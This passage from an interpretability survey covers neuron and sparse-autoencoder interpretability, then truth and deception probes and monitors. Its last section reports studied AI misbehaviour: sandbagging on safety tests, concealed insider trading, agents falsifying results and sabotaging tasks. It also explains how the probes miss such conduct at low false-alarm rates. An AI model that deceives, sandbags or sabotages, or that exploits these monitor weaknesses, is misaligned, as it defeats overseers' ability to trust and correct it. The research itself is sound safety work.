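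The results also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in the other runs. A list of the model's own features shouldn't change that much from one run to another.

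The most damaging result comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were largely random. In one version, the directions could barely move from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues note that such autoencoders score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. The random versions scored 0.87 for how well people or models could interpret the features, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding a named concept, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features.

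A random direction can seem meaningful because the activations already contain a lot of structure, and the texts that activate any one direction most strongly often have something in common. These tests therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. They remove much of the reason for preferring sparse autoencoders to the network's own neurons, though autoencoders may still be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons did as well as autoencoder features at giving a sparse account of what a model computes.

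### Cammarata's reversal

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis. It covers the two InceptionV1 examples, that network's messy late layers, and the neurons of current language models.

Gao Yunyi (2026) writes in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), a Chinese report on the essay, that Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. It responds to a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, as well as to cats and cars. Round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The whiskers in the old visualizations were a side effect of the method, which looked for the highest possible activation. ImageNet, the collection of photographs that InceptionV1 learned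 from, contains many animals, so such a search tends to add animal parts. The new visualizations stay closer to how real photographs activate the neuron.

A clear advantage of the V-shape explanation is that it covers inputs no one would have thought to test if they believed the neuron detected cats and cars. If the neuron detects V-shapes, it can also help the network recognize both cats and cars without confusing them, just as a wheel detector can help it recognize both buses and bicycles.

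The car circuit has a similar explanation. According to Gao Yunyi, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Cars seen from the front activate them, and the signal then goes on to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata's team followed the signal with automated agents that traced its effects and cut individual connections. The essay's central finding is that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons to recover a hidden car. Without one, the circuit isn't an example of superposition as *Zoom In* proposed it. Cammarata adds that the team had never seen another circuit of this kind, and knows of no other published example.

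Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, which Cammarata blames on the architecture. Adding improvements that later designers introduced to help deep layers learn made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. The small versions saved room by using broader concepts rather than by combining unrelated ones in the same neuron.

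A harsher test cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connections bypass this layer, so everything later layers receive has to pass through those ten neurons. Gao Yunyi reports that all ten were interpretable, and that one of them, for curves and rings, had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always leads to superposition. But the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also dropped common features instead of overlapping them, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Superposition is expected mainly for rare features, which are of little use in an early layer of an image network.

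### Poles and recursive generalization

Cammarata calls each sign of a neuron's activation a pole. At the negative pole, a neuron adds the reverse of its usual vector to the residual stream. Cammarata counts the two poles separately because they can have different functions. A negative activation may mean that something else is present, not just that the positive pole's concept is absent. For example, the V-shape neuron represents round shapes at its negative pole. A single neuron can therefore represent a different thing at each pole, whereas the logical networks used separate neurons to encode absence.

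In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The share of neurons with only one job may be lower than 90%. Among 100 neurons, about 20 of the 200 poles would lack a single main job. Those 20 poles could belong to 10 to 20 neurons, so 80 to 90 neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the positive and negative jobs may be unrelated.

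Earlier counts were much lower. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed since then, so we can't attribute the whole increase to neurons mixing fewer concepts.

Cammarata calls most of the remaining mixing recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each new thing it detected was related to the one before.

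In superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network groups concepts only because they don't interfere, so one grouping is almost as good as another. If that were right, separately trained models should group concepts differently. Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structures in language models aren't random and carry over between models with different architectures and training. This fits Cammarata's own view better than the arbitrary version of superposition. However, Gong and colleagues say the associations aren't yet fully intelligible, and they found that the structures influence what models do. Shared structure is also worrying, because an input that exploits a strange association in one model may work on another.

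*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post...* (Newsroom America, 2026) records several critical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

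### Predicting neurons from descriptions

Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers is divided into many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first tested whether a model needs its weak activations. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. So the model's prediction at a given token depends mostly on a small share of the neurons. But neurons that are weak on one token may be strong on another, so this doesn't show that 92% of them could be deleted permanently. The average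 can also hide damage on a few tokens, since the loss would rise by the same 2.9% if it almost quadrupled on one typical token in a hundred and didn't change on the others.

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things each neuron does. They looked at which earlier neurons drove it in a given context and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the contexts in which these connections were similar. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

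Finally, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each one. Given only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternatives were random text. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In another version of the test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired.

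The last result is the most informative, because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model gets from the neuron. The 95% figure is easier to achieve, because random text rarely comes close to a neuron's subject. It is also a poor measure of how well the description predicts rare activations. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the prediction is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In 1,000 passages, there would be about 50 false positives and one correct detection.

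The choice of texts could also matter because a neuron might play a different role in unusual text than in ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to interpret models mainly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, unusual tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

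### What counts as one concept

All these counts depend on what one treats as the same concept. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure shifts with the threshold for weak activations and with whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as three concepts or as one, depending on how strict the judge is. In small samples where Cammarata looked more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though a neuron that passes this test may still respond to more than one concept.

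How much neurons seem to mix concepts also depends on whether one looks at what activates them or what they contribute. Shone and Dunlap examined these contributions to reconsider three objections to studying neurons: that they fire on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, and checked the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

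A neuron can seem to mix concepts when judged by its inputs but not when judged by its output. For example, one neuron near the end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, and an automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't show what they have in common. But the program is John the Ripper and the author is John, and the neuron pushes the model toward "John" in both cases, so its effect on the output has a single function.

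In this sense, Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts at once in 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their figure therefore measures something different from what Cammarata counted. A neuron can pass their test while being active in many unrelated contexts if it makes the same contribution in each.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token.

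Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same happened in all four dense families.

| Family | Sizes compared | Increase in size | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
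|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers show how far a good description of each neuron is from an explanation of the model. To explain why the largest Gemma model chose a particular word, someone would have to account for the joint effect of hundreds of thousands of neurons, unless most of them turned out to be irrelevant. The numbers don't directly measure mixing, since each of the 286,000 neurons could have a single clear function.

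inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own result looks less sparse on a fuller count. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, a shared one that is active for every token. With that expert included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A rule that ranks all the neurons together does better and needs 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that only receives tokens of a certain kind will seem selective whatever it computes. In two mixture-of-experts models, the study replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their apparent selectivity comes from how the tokens are grouped. The study hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token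 itself.

### Superposition between the neurons

Even if most neurons have one job, superposition might still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a well-trained transformer working near its full capacity uses superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Among her reasons are that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, which she doubts would be worth correcting, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. She also points to a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into separate components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If those layers computed many more features than they had neurons, one would expect more active components than neurons.

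The stream of a real model has to compress because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons writing to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors per dimension. Under the lower limit that applied to the toy networks, the typical overlap between two of these vectors can't be less than about 0.016, however well training arranges them. This overlap is small, but many neurons write to the stream at once.

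*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how communicating through a narrow stream affects the connections between components. If one neuron writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a later neuron reads along (1, 0), the effective weight between them is 0.6, even if their functions are unrelated. Even a perfect list of features would have this problem, because the features would still communicate through the narrow stream. The paper calls such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components that never interact in ordinary text can have a large weight between them, which would mislead anyone trying to work out the model's program from its weights.

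Cammarata and Linsefors can both be right on most points. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so even if its neurons don't mix concepts, we can't infer from them how a transformer's residual stream stores features. And if a transformer's neurons don't mix concepts, its features may still overlap in the stream that connects those neurons.

### Describing a neuron and removing a concept

To correct a model, an engineer needs a good description of its neurons, but the concept to be removed must also depend on only a few neurons, and those neurons must do little else. The results on legibility don't imply either of the last two conditions.

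Recursive generalization explains why several things share a neuron, but it doesn't separate them. Switching off the neuron for "diy" also affects "do it yourself", as it would if the grouping were arbitrary. The John neuron has a clear function, but disabling it to make the model forget a password-cracking program would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They see this as encouraging for interpretation, because the fact is spread out but still readable. However, it makes a fact harder to remove without damaging related ones. If the right answer leads the next-best answer by 4 points, and twelve neurons each contribute 0.5 to that lead, an engineer has to switch off nine of them to change the answer. An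 unrelated fact that relies on one of those nine loses only 0.5 and will probably survive. A closely related fact that relies on eight of them loses 4 points, which is enough to cancel an equal lead.

In this example, removing a fact mostly damages the model's knowledge of related facts. Testing those facts would probably reveal damage that a test of only general abilities could miss.

Removing a direction from the residual stream avoids part of this difficulty, because it removes the contributions of all dozen neurons at once. But the directions in the stream overlap, so removing one can disturb unrelated features. An engineer has to choose between that risk and switching off neurons, which can leave other routes to the same answer.

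Some behaviours depend on a manageable number of neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They also found small groups of neurons that handled one step in a chain of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the neurons have no other use.

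### Training a network to be legible

Developers can train a network in a way that keeps its parts separate, instead of trying to understand an ordinary one. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

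Researchers tested the models on simple tasks and searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do each task with every other part fixed at its average value. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The model used one neuron to detect any quotation mark and another that was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text. When the researchers deleted the few connections in this circuit, the model could no longer do the task.

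Across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Their smaller size should make it easier to remove one behaviour without affecting others, although the study did not test this.

At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in Qwen3-32B.

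## Truth and deception detectors in language models: negation and false alarms

It may be possible to read one concept from a language model without explaining the whole model. Truth is an attractive choice because a probe that could tell which statements a model treats as true might also detect when the model is lying. Researchers have built many such probes, but some gave reversed answers when a sentence contained "not", and even accurate ones raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare.

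### Probes that fail on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a small classifier on a language model's activations, using affirmative statements labelled true or false. The classifier did well on new affirmative statements. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that it failed when they inserted "not" into similar statements. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

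Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how LLaMA-2 models represent simple statements about which country a city is in. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements lay on opposite sides, and adding "not" swapped them. In later layers, affirmative and negated statements separated into true and false along directions at right angles to each other, and in still later layers along the same direction.

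One possible cause is a feature for close association. Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence asserts or denies that Beijing is in China, so the association correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Probability can mislead a probe in a similar way. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth when the statements were affirmative, but −0.63 when they were negated, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

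Marks and Tegmark tested whether their probes detected only how probable a text was. They trained some probes only to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements together with their opposites transferred much better. In the larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", was more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish-English translations. A heuristic about numbers would hardly explain that accuracy.

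### The algebra of negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p*, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

topic average + *t***g** + *tp***q**

where **g** is a general truth direction and **q** is a polarity-sensitive one. In affirmative statements *p* is always +1, so the activations vary as *t*(**g** + **q**), and a probe trained only on them learns the direction **g** + **q**. Negated statements vary as *t*(**g** − **q**). The probe's reading of a negated statement, relative to the average, is therefore

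*t*(**g** + **q**) · (**g** − **q**) = *t*(|**g**|² − |**q**|²)

If **q** is shorter than **g**, the probe's reading for a negated statement has the right sign. If they are equally long, the reading is zero whether the statement is true or false. If **q** is longer, the reading has the wrong sign for every negated statement. For example, if **g** is (1, 0) and **q** is (0, 2), the probe's direction is (1, 2). A true affirmative statement at (1, 2) then gets a reading of 5, but a true negated one at (1, −2) gets −3.

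The formula doesn't depend on the angle between **g** and **q**, so this failure doesn't require superposition and can happen even in a layer with plenty of spare dimensions and no overlap between features. It happens because *p* never changes in the training set, which makes *t* and *tp* the same number. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, **q** cancels out of the averages, and the average activations for true and false statements differ by 2**g**.

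In LLaMA3-8B, the **q** direction classified affirmative statements well and got nearly every negated one wrong, as the formula implies. Bürger and colleagues built a detector from the **g** direction, with a correction for polarity, and tested it on 104 clear-cut answers that the model gave in role-play scenarios. In one, it played an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. The detector was about 95% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same statements. The two methods did about equally well on new topics in the same format as the training statements, so testing only on those wouldn't have revealed the difference.

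*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) later tested the account at other depths by training probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so reversing the sign of their readings would have ranked those statements almost perfectly.

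Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7 it was about 38% for **q** and 10% for **g**. Since variation grows with the square of a direction's length, |**g**|² − |**q**|² is negative there, which fits the reversal. At layer 12 each share was about 33%, and in the middle layers **g** had the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had used layer 12 of a closely related model. Their two-direction picture describes one stage of the computation, and a probe trained on the same sentences may work or fail depending on the layer it is used at.

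Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed probes' failures on negation more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But the study counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success. It also read the 8B model at layer 12, close to where the two directions balance in the instruction-trained version, so the choice of layer may explain that model's mixed result. The formula narrows the disagreement over whether models or probes are at fault, because the failure requires both a strong **q** in the model and a training set without negation.

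A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements doesn't detect truth in every setting. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC was only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the probes. For simple facts, probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular to those trained without it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that preceding sentences often changed a probe's output even when they were irrelevant to whether the statement was true.

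### When a good probe is a poor handle

In the balanced training set, if **g** and **q** aren't perpendicular, a probe along **g** also picks up some of **q**. Logistic regression may tilt its direction to avoid this. The tilt can improve detection, but it makes the direction worse for steering.

The earlier example of two overlapping features shows why. With "cat" stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), the direction that reads "cat" without picking up "happy" is (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to the activations would raise "cat" by 1.56 and lower "happy" by 0.94.

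Marks and Tegmark found a difference of this kind in LLaMA-2-13B. They trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then used the probes' directions to make the model treat false translations as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one. The direction between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.85, and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

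### Why would a model represent an exclusive-or?

The exclusive-or of two conditions holds when exactly one of them does. Apart from its sign, *tp* is the exclusive-or of truth and polarity, as four statements show:

| Statement | *t* | *p* | *tp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

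A linear probe can't reliably read *tp* from the two perpendicular directions along which a model represents *t* and *p*. In the plane of those directions, the four kinds of statement lie at the corners of a square, and *tp* has the same value at opposite corners. No straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other, so the best linear probe gets three of the four corners right, or 75%. A linear probe that does better is using another direction.

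For these statements, though, *tp* is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, so it simply records whether the claim would be true without the "not". A model could work that out first and then account for the "not". Truth would then be the exclusive-or of *tp* and whether the sentence is negated, and the supposedly odd direction **q** would represent the simpler fact. That would explain why **q** dominates the early layers and **g** the later ones.

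Other combinations have no obvious use. The forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes an experiment that put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each city statement. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, "Alice" at the start or the word "not". When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, the probes' accuracy was at most 75%, so a large number of dimensions isn't enough to explain the result. The effect may not be general, since one participant who tried a similar combination of "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews in a different model got no higher than 75%.

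One of several explanations participants proposed is that the model computes many combinations early, before it is clear which will be useful. Combinations with "not" may be especially worth computing routinely, since "not" changes the meaning of so much else.

Another explanation is interference between computations. If the same attention heads help to detect both "Alice" and "not", the model may represent each slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose that when both are present, the activation moves by an extra 0.1 along a third direction. A probe with weights 1, 1 and −20 on the three directions then outputs 1 if either is present alone and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 if both are. The probe outputs the exclusive-or exactly, although the model never computed it for any purpose. Such a probe would be fragile, because the large weight also multiplies any noise along the third direction by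 20. If this explanation is right, shared computation leaves traces that people using probes can mistake for a feature, but nobody in the discussion established that it is.

A property that never varies in a truth probe's training data can still distort the probe. If every training statement begins with "Alice", truth and its exclusive-or with "Alice" are indistinguishable, just as *t* and *tp* are when every statement is affirmative. In the experiment, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements still worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained without "not" transferred poorly to negated statements. By the same algebra, such a combination does little harm if its direction is much shorter than the truth direction.

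### When most alarms are false

A deception probe has to recognise that a model is misleading someone, which is different from recognising a false statement. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on cases such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance in safety tests. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

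At those rates, most alarms are false if deception is rare enough. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are deceptive. If the probe catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest conversations, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 honest conversations.

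The base-rate problem does not depend on how a network stores concepts. Random overlap between features can cause false positives, as in the toy networks, but wrongly flagging 1% of a million conversations produces 10,000 false alarms whatever the cause.

Later tests found lower detection rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of agents that ran on Google's Gemini and sometimes falsified their results. A second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processed each record, and the probe took that model's activations as input. The AUROC for falsification was 0.979, but the probe detected only 56.8% of the falsified runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. When the target also included concealment and equivocation, it detected 35.9% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

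A probe can have an AUROC of 0.979 despite such weak detection because AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate. A probe that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 2% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98, but it would be useless to a monitor that has to work at a rate of 1%.

The table gives the share of alarms that are right for three combinations of these rates, treating each conversation as a single turn.

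| Share of conversations that are deceptive | 95% caught, 1% false alarms | 57% caught, 2% false alarms | 19% caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 22% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 76% | 68% |

For the *AgentDecept* probe, the stricter threshold makes alarms less reliable because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the correct ones. Alarms are probably less reliable than the table suggests, because the false-alarm rates are for single turns and the detection rates are for whole runs. If one alarm were enough to flag a run, and errors on different turns were independent, a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn would flag about a third of honest 20-turn runs. The probe also provides limited information about the deception, since it reads how GLM responds to the text and not what happened inside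 Gemini.

The alternative to a probe is often a second language model that reads the transcript, but it also makes mistakes. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, with both set to a 1% false-alarm rate. Their AUROCs were closer. On politically motivated falsehoods, one probe design reached an AUROC of 0.98, while an ensemble of linear probes reached 0.89. The activations therefore held information that the linear probes missed, so the lower score would have been weak evidence that the model had mixed its concepts beyond recovery.

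A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another detector with the same rates examines every conversation that the 95% probe flags. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. If it instead repeats a tenth of the probe's false alarms, about 1,000 false ones remain, and only 8% of the remaining alarms are correct.

### What deception probes respond to

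A low false-alarm rate on ordinary chat doesn't show that a probe responds to deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the 1969 Moon landing was staged. For each question, they collected the character's false answer and the same model's true answer as an ordinary assistant.

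In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by distinguishing the character's prompt from the assistant's. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. In the third, the correct answer disobeyed an instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, including a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

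| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
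| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The old probes in the table tended to rate a wrong answer that followed the rules as truer than a right answer that broke them. This is partly because the probes were trained on ordinary lies. Developers train models to be honest, so an ordinary lie also breaks a rule, and a probe can learn to detect the rule-breaking instead of the lie.

The new probe is also linear. Its training data resembles that of the first probe in the table, but von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. The probe's perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, since they designed the data to separate truth from obedience. The improvement on the character test is better evidence, because a linear probe could detect truth there once the training examples distinguished it from obedience. No choice of examples would have helped if overlap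 between features had made the two inseparable, so these failures came mainly from correlations in the data.

Removing the known correlations may leave others. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe almost perfectly separated truth from obedience and two other confounding properties. But its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know why.

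The study's definition of a lie is also debatable. It counts a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the user has asked the model to play a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues defend this on safety grounds, because a user can be misled either way, but they accept that such statements aren't clear examples of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained on Gemma 2 9B detect intent more than specific content. A probe for intent could correctly ignore a character's sincere mistake, and the study would still count that as a missed lie.

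*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares the probe that does best on average with the best one for each of ten deception datasets. The per-dataset scores are optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same data. Someone monitoring a real model also wouldn't know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

### Neurons as detectors

A truth or deception probe usually combines thousands of activations. An alternative is to monitor a single neuron whose function is already clear, which is more attractive if most neurons have one main job. A linear probe can reproduce any neuron in its layer by giving that neuron a weight of 1 and all the others 0, so the best possible probe is at least as good as the best neuron. But a probe can also more easily fit chance patterns in its training data. The probes in the "Alice" experiment were trained on about 2,400 statements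 and had 5,120 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream. With fewer examples than weights, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones.

Choosing a single neuron as a detector is a way of fitting the data, even though the only parameter left to set is a threshold. Suppose an engineer has ten harmful texts and ten harmless ones, and looks for a neuron that is more active on every harmful text than on any harmless one. A neuron with random activations has a 1 in 184,756 chance of doing this. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so if their activations were random and independent, about two or three would be expected to pass by chance. The engineer would need to test on new examples to rule these out.

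In 2024 Anthropic compared detectors for text about biological weapons, some built on the features of a sparse autoencoder and others on the model's raw activations. The features had advantages in a few situations, but they added considerable complexity, and the raw activations were a strong baseline. A good detector therefore doesn't require separating the model's concepts first. Anthropic also thought that such classifiers might fail on different inputs than fine-tuning or system prompts do, which would make it worthwhile to combine the classifiers with those methods.

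Harmful text is hard to detect because much of it resembles legitimate text. Even a neuron that responded only to text about dangerous pathogens, and to nothing unrelated, would respond to a vaccine paper as well as to a plan for an attack. Those false alarms would occur because the chosen concept is too broad.

### A detector inside the model

Models also have detectors of their own, and a false positive in one can change the model's answer to a user. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The features it describes are estimates, because they were found with a tool related to the sparse autoencoder.

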